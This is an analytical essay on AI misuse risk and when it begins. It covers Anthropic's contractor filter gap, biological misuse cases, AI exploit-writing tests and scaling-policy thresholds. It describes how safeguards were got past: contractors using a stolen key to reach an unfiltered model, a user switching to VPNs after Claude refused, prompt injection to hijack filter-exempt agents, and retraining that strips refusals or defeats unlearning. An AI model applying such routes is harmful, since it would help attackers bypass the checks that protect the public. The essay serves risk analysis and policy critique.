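Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. According to the commentary, the reasoning is that a would-be attacker needs weeks of help rather than a few exchanges. thezvi disagrees. An attacker may be stuck on only one or two problems, and a single good answer could make a big difference. A patient contractor could also have spread a project over many short conversations, since the average was 2,660 exchanges per person, or about eight a day for eleven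 months. Anthropic's argument is reasonable for a novice who needs help with everything, but less so for someone who already has most of the skills.

### People, exchanges and months

Suppose the review would have caught any misuse, and that there was none. The rule of three then gives different bounds depending on what counts as a trial:

| Unit | Number without misuse | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
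| Person | 50,000 | 1 in 17,000 people |
| Exchange | 133 million | 1 in 44 million exchanges |
| Month | 11 | 0.27 cases a month, or 3.3 a year |

For an exact repeat of the same gap, all three bounds give the same result: there could be up to three cases. They give different results in other settings. A hypothetical public service with 10 million users who each have 100 exchanges a year would handle a billion exchanges annually. If the bound for people holds there, up to 600 users might misuse the model, whereas if the bound for exchanges holds, up to 23 exchanges might be harmful in the whole year.

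The bound for people is better than the bound for exchanges because the rule requires independent trials, and one person's exchanges are far from independent. A contractor who has no wish to build a weapon on Monday will almost certainly have none on Tuesday, so we learn little more from 2,660 harmless exchanges with that contractor than from the first few. For a question about people's intentions, 133 million exchanges without misuse are therefore effectively a sample of 50,000 people.

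The contractors' good behaviour is rather poor evidence of how attackers would behave, though it is decent evidence about contractors. Most of these people had signed up for paid work, and if they didn't know that the filters were off, hardly any would have joined to take advantage of it. An attacker who went looking for an unfiltered model would be a very different sort of user.

### Two reasons to revise the rating

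Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), published while the gap was still open, rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". In August, the company raised its rating for February to "low". There are two good reasons to raise an estimate of past risk even after a search found no misuse.

In February, thousands of people had access to a model without the filters assumed in the rating. If risk depends on what could have happened, the risk that month was higher than Anthropic thought, even if none of the 50,000 contractors misused the model. Someone who dates the risk from first use would have no reason to revise the February rating because of that access alone.

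The discovery also raises a question of trust. According to The Next Web, Anthropic writes that it points to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The February report had not treated the human feedback platforms as a source of risk, so its low rating partly reflected the fact that nobody had examined them.

The difference matters because different evidence bears on each reason. The exposure on these platforms ended when Anthropic turned the filters on in April, and the search of old transcripts is relevant to how much harm it could have done. Neither the repair nor the search does much to restore trust, because only checks on other systems could show whether a setting is wrong there too.

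Anthropic thinks the gap itself was very unlikely to have done harm, so the loss of trust probably deserves more weight. A second failure occurred on the same platforms. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had obtained an access key and were using models for their own purposes. One of the models was Mythos Preview, which they could access without the biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning of it, but needed the outsider's tip to discover it. thezvi agrees that undiscovered gaps are the main worry, and adds that a person who claims to have beaten the filters may well have found a route that had no filters.

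### Biological weapons before any known attack

Developers added safeguards without waiting for a biological attack. According to Hvylya's account of a TIME investigation, a controlled trial in February 2025 indicated that a forthcoming version of Claude could help terrorists make biological weapons. Members of Anthropic's testing team spent hours going through the results and still weren't sure whether the model was safe. Anthropic delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 10 days, and in May it released the first models with filters. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the company's task as finding, measuring and reducing the prospects of misuse.

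Forecasters also tie the risk to what models can do. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving, which OpenAI's o3 model had already done. With strict controls on both models and DNA orders, the estimate fell to 0.4%.

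These are only judgements, but the absence of such an epidemic is too little evidence to correct them, because there would almost certainly have been none even if the risk had risen fivefold. The chance of 19 months without one is 99.5% if the risk is 0.3% a year, and 97.7% if it is 1.5%.

Anthropic's own estimates for new types of biological and chemical weapons cover a much wider range. By thezvi's account, they run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, and even the top figure may be too low, because Anthropic puts the chance that someone would use a finished weapon, or release it by accident, at only 5–20% per decade. The highest estimate is 400 times the lowest, yet under both, 19 months without an incident are more than 99% likely.

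Experiments are more informative than an absence of observed misuse, but they can also miss a real effect. The laboratory trial with 153 novices found no significant effect of AI. Only about 5% of those with AI and 7% of those without it completed the core series of tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. Anthropic's August report cites a study of 2025 models that estimated a 1.42-fold uplift. thezvi isn't very worried by an uplift of that size and is more concerned about models that enable people to do something they couldn't have done at all.

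The same caution applies to tests with experts. An outside review by MCNAIR examined how Anthropic decided that a later model, Mythos 5.1, couldn't replace the rare expertise needed for a new type of weapon. Most of Anthropic's case rests on experts who tried the model and found its judgement and ideas lacking. There may have been fewer than ten, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. If ten experts get no dangerous help, up to 26% of similar experts might still get some. With three experts, the figure is 63%. Treating each expert as a single yes-or-no trial is crude, since a good expert can explain why a model fails, but the number of experts is still uncomfortably small.

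Evidence of attempted misuse appeared in September 2026. On September 8, Google reported that someone had tried to get a complete guide to making biological weapons from its Gemini model (Capital FM, *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons*, 2026). Two days later, Anthropic published five cases of research that could have supported such weapons. It wrote that no company had yet publicly shared evidence of possible misuse of this kind (Zimmermann, *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons*, 2026). Google's report was apparently too recent or too brief for Anthropic to count it.

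In one case, a user with links to a military research institute asked Claude to help write a grant application for a project that would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus to make it more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the description of the project. Anthropic's filters flagged the request in May. When Claude refused, the user tried to reach less restricted models through VPNs, which disguise where a person is connecting from. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports other cases involving bird flu in mammals, orthopoxviruses (the group that includes smallpox) and toxic peptides from venom.

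None of this was an attack, and it is hard to say how much of it was misuse, because the same experiments can lead to a vaccine and people who want a weapon don't usually say so. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research projects. The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* (2026) quotes the company as saying that most were ordinary civilian science and some could also have had military uses. The count of biological misuse could be zero, five or something else, depending on what the analyst counts as misuse.

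The cases show that the earlier lack of public reports didn't mean that nobody had attempted misuse. They date from late 2025 to mid-2026, yet as of August no company had reported any such attempts. Even if nobody misused a model in 2025, that would be weak evidence about 2026, because the models have changed. Anthropic now says that its 2025 models, such as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, were well below the level at which they could help a skilled user with dangerous research, but it can't give the same assurance about its current models.

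thezvi expects the silence to last for some time in any case, because few people want to kill on that scale and most people who could do something never get round to it. The first attack will therefore probably come well after models have made one possible.

### When silence is good evidence

We can sometimes learn a lot from the absence of reports. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report on automated research. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any important field. METR found the argument inadequate. It rested partly on a small staff survey with poorly framed questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

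METR accepted the conclusion anyway. Since the model's release, METR's own tests had indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't do this kind of work, and there had been no public reports of the model automating any important field. METR treated the absence of reports as evidence of low risk only months after the release.

The inference is sound here because success would have been hard to miss. Many companies and laboratories had the model, automated research would have been very valuable to them, and most would have publicized it. Suppose that before the release an analyst saw a 10% chance that the model could automate research in a field, and a 90% chance of a public report by May if it could. After hearing nothing, the analyst should lower the 10% to about 1%.

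Now suppose the analyst also gives a 10% chance that a model can enable a small group to build a biological weapon. Even if it can, there may be only a 1% chance that, in the same few months, someone carries out an attack and investigators link it to AI. The absence of such a report then lowers the 10% to 9.9%. The analyst heard of no misuse in either case, and the results differ only because the two capabilities, if real, had different chances of producing a report.

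METR's inference has limits, because an AI company or an army that had automated its research might keep quiet about it. A lack of reports of full automation is also weak evidence against partial automation, and METR criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that research could speed up a lot before any model can do all of it.

Anthropic uses the lack of known cases of one crime to judge the risk of another. Some of its customers' agents are exempt from the biological filters, and an attacker might hijack one with a prompt injection, by hiding instructions in text that the agent reads. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a commentary, explains that anyone who could do this reliably could also make hijacked agents do ordinary work for free. That would appeal to far more people than biological weapons do, and nobody is known to have managed it on a significant scale. If people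 with a strong financial motive have failed to do it, terrorists would probably find it hard too.

This is better evidence than the lack of biological attacks, because plenty of people want free computing. But it is weakened by the fact that they have an easier way to get it. The activist who attacked European political parties in spring 2026 ran AI agents on stolen access keys, and someone who can steal a key has little reason to learn how to hijack an agent.

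## What earlier releases had already made possible

Sometimes nobody has misused a capability because nobody has noticed it. In the example of the exploit-writing model, the public gets access in March. Suppose that in May a researcher finds that an older model, which the company released the previous September, can write the same exploits if it has a debugger, a tool for watching a program as it runs. Programmers have used debuggers for decades, so a criminal could have done this in September. The researcher's finding moves the date of first public availability back six months, although it changes only what people know.

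The company can also use the discovery to argue that its new model, released in March, may have added hardly any risk if the public already had the capability.

### Capabilities that come to light late

Pilz, Heim and Brown described the problem early, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). They expected the companies that spend most on computing to build the first models with dangerous capabilities, but thought those companies might not notice all of them. Without rigorous testing, some capabilities may become apparent only once a model is broadly available, including to malicious actors. This is partly because a model's practical abilities may emerge abruptly even though its measured performance, such as its accuracy on test data, improves continuously.

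Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that if a company releases a model without much elicitation, a technique discovered later may reveal that the safeguards were insufficient. But there is always some way to get a better result out of a model, so testers have no obvious place to stop.

How far back the date moves depends on when people could first have used the technique. A criminal could have given the old model a debugger in September. If the researcher had instead relied on a program first published in January, the date would move back only to January, because nobody could have used that program to get the exploits out of the old model before then.

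OpenAI looked for hidden abilities in its two gpt-oss models before it published their weights in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) retrained the larger model using methods available to an attacker with strong technical skills and at least $1 million to spend on computing. On one set of questions about biological threats, the ordinary model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version outscored human experts. The retrained version still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though OpenAI had trained it on that task. Taking its most common answer over many attempts didn't help.

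In this case, elicitation added a great deal where the model had been refusing and less where it lacked the skill. But testers can't always tell refusal from lack of skill. Developers sometimes try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research that defeated leading methods for doing this by training models on as few as ten unrelated examples. A tester who didn't try this might conclude that the knowledge was gone.

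Cheaper computing lets attackers with less money use a capability later on. Pilz and colleagues report that from 2012 to 2022, better algorithms halved the computing needed for one image-recognition task every nine months. If the cost of retraining a language model fell at that rate, a job that cost $1 million in August 2025 would cost about $500,000 in May 2026 and $250,000 in February 2027. The falling cost wouldn't change when an attacker who had $1 million all along could first pay for the job. An attacker with $250,000 could first pay for it in about February 2027, and the model's developer may have stopped testing it by then.

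### AISLE's test

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, it showcased several old software flaws that the model had found, including one each in the operating systems FreeBSD and OpenBSD. Within days, Stanislav Fort reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that much smaller models could spot them too. Fort founded AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and repair software flaws.

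The FreeBSD flaw was 17 years old and could give an attacker complete control of a machine that shares files over a network. Fort's team extracted the function that contained the flaw, told each model that the function handled data from the network, and asked it to assess the function's security. Each model got a single request and no tools. All eight models found the flaw, including gpt-oss-20b, which cost 11 cents per million tokens (words or parts of words).

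They did much worse on the OpenBSD flaw. It had gone unnoticed for 27 years and involves an error in how the system compares very large numbers. Only gpt-oss-120b worked out the whole problem, and another open-weight model, Kimi K2, worked out part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, called the OpenBSD code "robust". Fort acknowledges that the requests often contained hints, such as advice to consider this kind of arithmetic.

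Critics replied that spotting a flaw in a preselected passage is much easier than finding it in a whole operating system, a search that AISLE's test left out. Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that running the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times cost just under $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be.

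Another critic, Chase Brower, gave gpt-oss-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort thought this was a fair test and repeated it with seven models. They found the flaw in the original code every time but raised false alarms in 13 of 19 runs on the repaired code. If a project had 10,000 functions and one serious flaw, a model with that error rate would flag the flawed function along with about 6,800 sound ones. That probably exaggerates the problem, since a freshly repaired function looks more suspicious than most code. Gpt-oss-120b raised no false alarms in three runs on the repaired function, but that is too few runs to rule out frequent false alarms.

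Fort answers that a good system around the model can narrow the search and filter out false alarms. Anthropic also used such a system. It had the model rank files by how likely each was to contain a flaw, started with the most likely ones, and had another copy of the model check the results. But Mythos Preview did most of this work itself, whereas people did it for the models in AISLE's test.

AISLE's earlier work is better evidence than the eight-out-of-eight result. By Fort's account, the company has used a range of models to find more than 180 flaws in over 30 real projects since mid-2025, and outsiders have confirmed them. So at least a company with AISLE's expertise could find unknown flaws with AI well before Mythos Preview. A criminal who downloaded gpt-oss would have had the model but not the rest of AISLE's system.

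### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Mythos Preview's larger advance was in writing exploits. Carlini and colleagues had earlier asked Anthropic's Opus 4.6 to exploit flaws it had found in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, the code in web pages. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits and gained partial control of the program in 29 more attempts.

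None of the 181 exploits would have been enough to take over an up-to-date user's computer, because Mozilla had already repaired the flaws and the exploits ran in a test program without Firefox's outer layers of protection. The comparison between the models also needs some care, because Carlini and colleagues don't give the exact number of attempts for either one, and two successes are so few that chance matters a lot. If they had run the earlier experiment again, Opus 4.6 might well have succeeded four times, or not at all.

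Tests designed by outside researchers also found a large gap. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitGym, in which models try to exploit 898 known flaws in widely used software. Given two hours per flaw, Mythos Preview succeeded using the intended flaw 157 times and Opus 4.6 15 times. This tenfold difference is probably a better guide to the size of the advance than the gap between 2 and 181.

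Fort's team had asked the small models only to describe how an exploit might work. The models gave sensible answers, but none proposed Mythos Preview's method of delivering an attack that was too long to send in one piece. Several suggested alternatives, which nobody tested. Fort expected the gap to narrow if models could use tools. In ExploitBench, which Cheng and colleagues also report, models could take up to 300 steps to exploit each of 41 flaws in a component of Chrome. Mythos Preview gained full control of the component in 21 cases, and no other model did so with the standard set-up. One other model did so in two cases with a proprietary system built around it, so better elicitation closed only a small part of the gap.

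| Ability | Available before April 2026 | New with Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting the FreeBSD flaw in a function that someone has picked out | To anyone, in open-weight models, by August 2025 | Little |
| Finding serious flaws across whole projects | To AISLE from mid-2025, and to users of Opus 4.6 by February 2026 | More flaws, and more severe ones |
| Writing working exploits without help | Rarely, with Opus 4.6 | Often |

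AISLE's test is good evidence that models could spot some serious flaws by August 2025 or earlier when given the right passage of code. The test doesn't change the date for reliably writing exploits, which only Anthropic's staff and partners could do in April 2026, using Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview also reduced the skill required. Carlini and colleagues describe engineers with no formal security training who asked it for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

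### The argument from marginal risk

Companies can use what earlier models made possible to justify a new release:

1. A company should judge a release by the harm it adds, leaving out harm that would happen anyway.
2. Attackers already have other models that can do the dangerous thing, and they will go on having them.
3. The new model does it only slightly better, if at all, and makes it little cheaper or easier.
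4. So releasing the new model adds little risk.

OpenAI used a version of this argument for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek's R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3, three open-weight models from Chinese companies. On most of the biological tests, at least one of these already did about as well as the ordinary version of gpt-oss. The retrained version was generally the best of the open-weight models, and Wallace and colleagues accept that the release might add a small amount of dangerous biological capability. Their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

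Estimates of what earlier releases had already made possible depend on how well testers elicit the older models' capabilities. Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain the Chinese models, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do and overestimated what gpt-oss would add. They also compared gpt-oss with a version of OpenAI's hosted model o3 that didn't refuse requests, as an upper limit on what an attacker could get out of the public version. This comparison understates what gpt-oss added for anyone who couldn't get past o3's safeguards.

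Hosted models are also a poor baseline. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a company can quickly withdraw them. An open-weight model that is only as capable as a hosted one may therefore make a temporary risk permanent.

The premises also have to be about the same capability. AISLE's test is evidence about finding flaws, so it doesn't show that a public release of Mythos Preview would have added little risk of flaws being exploited.

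### A baseline that keeps rising

Even if a company gets all of this right, total risk can rise without limit when each release only has to be about as safe as the last. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario, and Bengio and colleagues repeat the warning in the 2026 edition. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* suggests that the risk could grow exponentially.

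Suppose the yearly chance of some catastrophe is 0.1% with the models already available. Two companies take turns releasing open-weight models. Each approves a release if it raises that chance by no more than a quarter compared with the chance after its rival's last release, and every release raises it by the full quarter.

| Release | Yearly chance afterwards | Compared with the last release | Compared with the start |
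|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125% | 1.25 times | 1.25 times |
| 2 | 0.16% | 1.25 times | 1.6 times |
| 4 | 0.24% | 1.25 times | 2.4 times |
| 7 | 0.48% | 1.25 times | 4.8 times |
| 10 | 0.93% | 1.25 times | 9.3 times |

Every release passes, and each company can truthfully say that none of its models added much. With a release every two months, the chance of catastrophe rises ninefold in 20 months, and nobody has considered whether that rise is acceptable. A fixed limit of 0.025 percentage points per release would slow the rise, so the chance would reach 0.35% after ten releases, but it could still keep growing with each release.

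The series is based on defences staying the same. The 2025 report notes that better defences could keep marginal risk low even as models improve. If people repaired software or tightened checks on dangerous materials quickly enough, the yearly chance might stay at 0.1% or even fall.

Blocking the tenth release would keep the chance at 0.75% instead of 0.93%, but it wouldn't return it to 0.1%. This is a good reason to use marginal risk when deciding about that one model. The total risk is a matter for governments, or for agreements between companies.

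But the marginal figure can leave out part of a release's effect. If the first company had held back its first model, the rival's model would have raised the chance by 56% above its starting level, and the rival's own rule would have blocked its release. The first release therefore added 25% directly and also made the next one permissible. How much this matters depends on whether rivals follow such rules, since a company that intends to release its model regardless doesn't need an earlier release to justify it.

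### Rivals' models in company frameworks

Anthropic's earlier safety policy committed the company to reducing the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other companies did. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), takes rivals into account. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

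Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other developers' models. If Anthropic judges that the industry-wide risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the risk report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it.

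These rules would make a rise like the one in the series easier to see, but they set no limit on it. Anthropic also decides for itself whether industry-wide risk is high enough to trigger the extra conditions. Its definition of marginal risk analysis, which refers to risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", is too generous if one company's releases affect what others are willing to release.

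For one danger, Anthropic does use something like a fixed baseline. It asks whether a model can replace the rare experts a team would otherwise need for a new type of weapon. A footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Measured against 2023, a series of small improvements would eventually add up to a large one.

Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.3. They recommend comparing open-weight models with existing tools and with hosted models. A model that exceeds the best closed models should get the most intensive testing, including an outside audit, while one well below them needs only a simplified evaluation. On this rule alone, a model that required an audit in 2026 might need only a simplified evaluation in 2028 because closed models had improved.

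Tse and colleagues warn that small increases can compound, and they ask developers to review periodically whether the threshold for release should change. They also set "red lines" for particular dangers, such as biological weapons, and say a developer should suspend a release that crosses one, whatever its rivals have done. Combining a relative test with an absolute limit seems sounder than using a relative test alone, provided companies are willing to enforce the limit.

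GLM-5.3 is now part of the baseline. Z.ai gave it to vetted security partners first, then opened wider access, and published the weights last. The next developer of an open-weight model that writes exploits equally well can argue that the new model adds little risk. That argument will be hard to answer because nobody can withdraw GLM-5.3.

### Remedies after release

A company that discovers a dangerous capability in an old hosted model can still retire the model or restrict it, as Anthropic did when it turned on the missing filters for its contractors. This can stop people from getting more exploits or instructions, but the company can't take back the ones they already have.

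Once a model's weights are open, most of the remaining measures depend on people other than the developer. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete a model, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to many casual misusers. A determined attacker can find a copy elsewhere or may already have one. The sites also host so many models that they struggle to identify and remove those that break their rules, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Tse and colleagues add that the original restrictions on a model's use often don't carry over to modified versions that people upload.

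Tse and colleagues suggest looking for indirect signs of how people use downloaded copies by studying the abuse of similar hosted models and watching public sites for modified versions. If a model is found after release to pose an unacceptable risk, they say only that the response must come from the wider ecosystem.

This makes protections built in before release more valuable, but the evidence on them is mixed. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material from the training data can be ten times as effective against malicious retraining as defences added afterwards. But when OpenAI roughly halved some of the biological data it used for gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on the model's biological skills. The remaining data may have been enough for the model to learn from.

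Late discovery also makes it harder for researchers to disclose what they find safely. Anthropic normally gives software makers up to 135 days to repair a flaw before it publishes the details. A researcher who finds a hidden capability in a hosted model can likewise tell the company and wait for it to act. An open-weight model has no equivalent repair, and publishing the technique shows attackers how to use the copies they already have. Wallace and colleagues described their retraining only in general terms and kept the retrained model private. A researcher could also warn likely targets, such as the makers of vulnerable software, before publishing.

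Software makers can search their own code with the same models that attackers use. Carlini and colleagues think companies that haven't yet searched their code with AI could probably find many hundreds of flaws using models that were already public in April 2026. Each flaw they repair leaves one fewer for an attacker with an old copy of a model to find.

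## Which date company policies and laws start from

A model can be dangerous for months before anyone finds out, but a company can only follow a rule that starts from something it can observe. Policies and laws therefore start from events such as a test result, a release or an incident. Each choice of event implies an assumption about when the risk begins, even if the drafters chose it mainly because it was easy to identify.

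### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares three kinds of limit. A compute threshold is based on how much computing a developer uses to train a model. A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm. Some other industries already have risk thresholds. Britain's nuclear regulator, for example, considers a plant unacceptable if it gives a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, and broadly acceptable if the chance is below 1 in a million.

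A developer can know how much computing power training will use before it ends, and can test the model's capabilities soon afterwards. Risk is harder to measure because it depends on much more than the model. Koessler and colleagues observe that AI companies mostly set capability thresholds by asking whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and seldom consider how likely that harm is. This can make the thresholds too strict, for instance if malicious actors have no access to the model.

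Suppose a regulator allows the exploit-writing model to raise the yearly chance of a major cyberattack by at most one percentage point, and this time the model's filters work at first. The figures are invented. The model adds 0.01 points in January, when only staff use it, and 0.3 points after its public release in March. In June somebody publishes a way around the filters, and the added risk rises to 2 points. The model crosses a capability threshold in January and the risk threshold in June, four months before the first attack, although the model hasn't changed.

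A capability threshold alone gives the date of development. Companies turn it into a rule about availability by requiring a model above the threshold to have adequate safeguards before they take a risky step, usually release. A company with such a rule treats the release date as the day the risk would begin without safeguards. It acts before any misuse occurs and doesn't have to estimate how much there will be.

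Koessler and colleagues recommend a compromise because risk estimates are still unreliable and companies have an incentive to make them low. Under their proposal, a company first decides how much risk is acceptable, then works out which capabilities would push risk above that level, and bases its decisions mainly on those capabilities. This seems sensible, but the company considers the likelihood of harm only when it sets the threshold. In the example, the company would need to make a new estimate in June, and it could not learn this by testing the model's abilities.

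### Thresholds that depend on use

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, lists its thresholds under the heading "Capability or usage threshold". The two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons concern only what a model can do. The misalignment threshold, which covers sabotage by AI systems, also concerns how people use those systems. It applies to systems that are "highly relied on", have extensive access to sensitive assets, and are at least moderately able to pursue goals on their own and to deceive.

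The same model can be above or below this threshold depending on how people use it. It is below if a few testers run it on an isolated machine, but may be above if it writes much of the company's code and helps train its successor. The onset comes when staff start to depend on the model, which is closer to first practical use than to first availability, although the use is ordinary work and may be harmless. This is a reasonable choice for sabotage, because a model that nobody relies on has few opportunities for it, but it would be a poor one for biological weapons, where one person with access may be enough to cause harm.

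Anthropic's threshold for automated research can be met even before the capability is available. The company considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it should "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress that automation plausibly explains. At double pace, one year brings two years' progress, so if a normal year's improvements were worth a ninefold increase in computing, that year's would be worth an 81-fold increase.

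*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Both statements can be true, since the one to investors was about where the company's research is heading rather than a particular model.

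Measurements alone would have given a less definite answer. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which ranges from well below a doubling to well above one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. A rule that applied only after clear measurements would start late, and Anthropic has admitted that it once recognized a significant acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't check a forecast. Zinner notes that the company hasn't said which future models it has in mind, or how much acceleration it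 expects from them.

The November statement also leaves unclear whether Anthropic must already get outside reviews of heavily redacted risk reports. The company must get one if the report covers a model that crosses the research threshold. If only future models cross it, the company could argue that this duty hasn't started.

A company can also move the date by rewriting the threshold. In July, Anthropic specified that steady or slowing progress would not count as crossing the research threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. It said, plausibly, that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". But thezvi expects any leading company whose model crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way to change the threshold or otherwise ignore it. He accepts that companies should sometimes relax their rules, but wants much stronger justification when a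 decision about a model is already pending.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also base their rules on capabilities. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model with "High" capability needs safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. The framework also covers significant agents that OpenAI uses only internally. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety review before the external launch of a model that reaches a critical capability level. The company extended such reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

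Both frameworks mostly treat the risk as starting when a capability becomes available, and neither requires observed misuse. OpenAI's "Critical" level applies earliest, before anyone has the finished model. Google DeepMind's condition that internal deployment be large-scale resembles Anthropic's condition about reliance, because under either one a small trial and company-wide use of the same model can fall under different rules.

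### When Anthropic has to publish

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering all the models it has released and some that it uses only internally. Version 3.4 also requires an analysis of a single model between reports in two cases:

- Anthropic publicly deploys a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public.
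- Anthropic determines that an internally deployed model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of the models it has already analysed. It then has 30 days to publish.

In both cases the company has to explain the risk but doesn't have to wait for approval before people use the model. The rule for internal models also leaves out chemical and biological weapons. If staff had a model far better at designing pathogens, the 30 days wouldn't start unless the model also posed a greater risk of misalignment or automated research.

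The rule for internal models matters because some models never reach the public. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that Model 2 is one of many exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release. thezvi describes Model 2 as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. A rule that started only at release would never apply to it. Anthropic's August report covered Model 2, but only as of July 15. The Indian Express reports that two later unreleased models, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between August and October. The next regular report may not appear until February 2027, and it has to cover these two models only if Anthropic determines that they pose significantly greater risks.

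General release may also become a less useful marker of which capabilities companies have. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. During such a pause, a company's staff can keep using stronger and stronger models without triggering any rule that starts at general release.

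### The dispute over Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview shows how much can depend on the choice of event. Anthropic's staff got the model on February 24, 2026, the day its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect. Some outside partners had the model for several weeks before Anthropic announced it on April 7 and published a discussion of its risks. A critic argues in *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* that the discussion may have been late on two counts.

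The critic's charge about partners is the stronger one. Version 3.0 required a discussion "when we publicly deploy" a model significantly more capable than those in the last risk report. Anthropic agreed that Mythos Preview was significantly more capable than Opus 4.6, and treated the requirement as applying on April 7. That day it gave access to more than 40 further organisations, but its launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, seem to have had the model already. The critic sees no principled reason to treat the two groups differently, and would count giving the model to anyone outside Anthropic as public deployment.

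Anthropic could reply that a small research programme isn't public in the ordinary sense, and that public deployment began only when it announced the model. On an even narrower reading, the April 7 release wasn't public either, because ordinary customers still couldn't use the model, so the discussion came early. Anthropic would have complied with the policy on that reading, but it fits badly with the company's system card, which presents the discussion as a requirement. The policy didn't define public deployment, so it is hard to be certain that Anthropic broke it. But if the discussion was meant to inform people before companies with access to much of the internet's infrastructure started using the model, it came several weeks late.

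The other charge concerns use inside Anthropic. Under version 3.0, the company had 30 days to publish after determining that an internal model posed "significant risks above and beyond" those of its public models. Anthropic published 42 days after giving staff access. It was therefore late only if it made that determination in roughly the first 12 days, rather than later or not at all.

The critic considers this charge uncertain, and there are at least three readings on which Anthropic complied. It may have made the determination after about March 8. It may have decided the model was outside the rule, since it rated the misalignment risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", and a very low risk may not be significant. Version 3.0 also automatically covered any model Anthropic was using for "large-scale, fully autonomous research", but the company may not have thought its use of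 Mythos Preview qualified.

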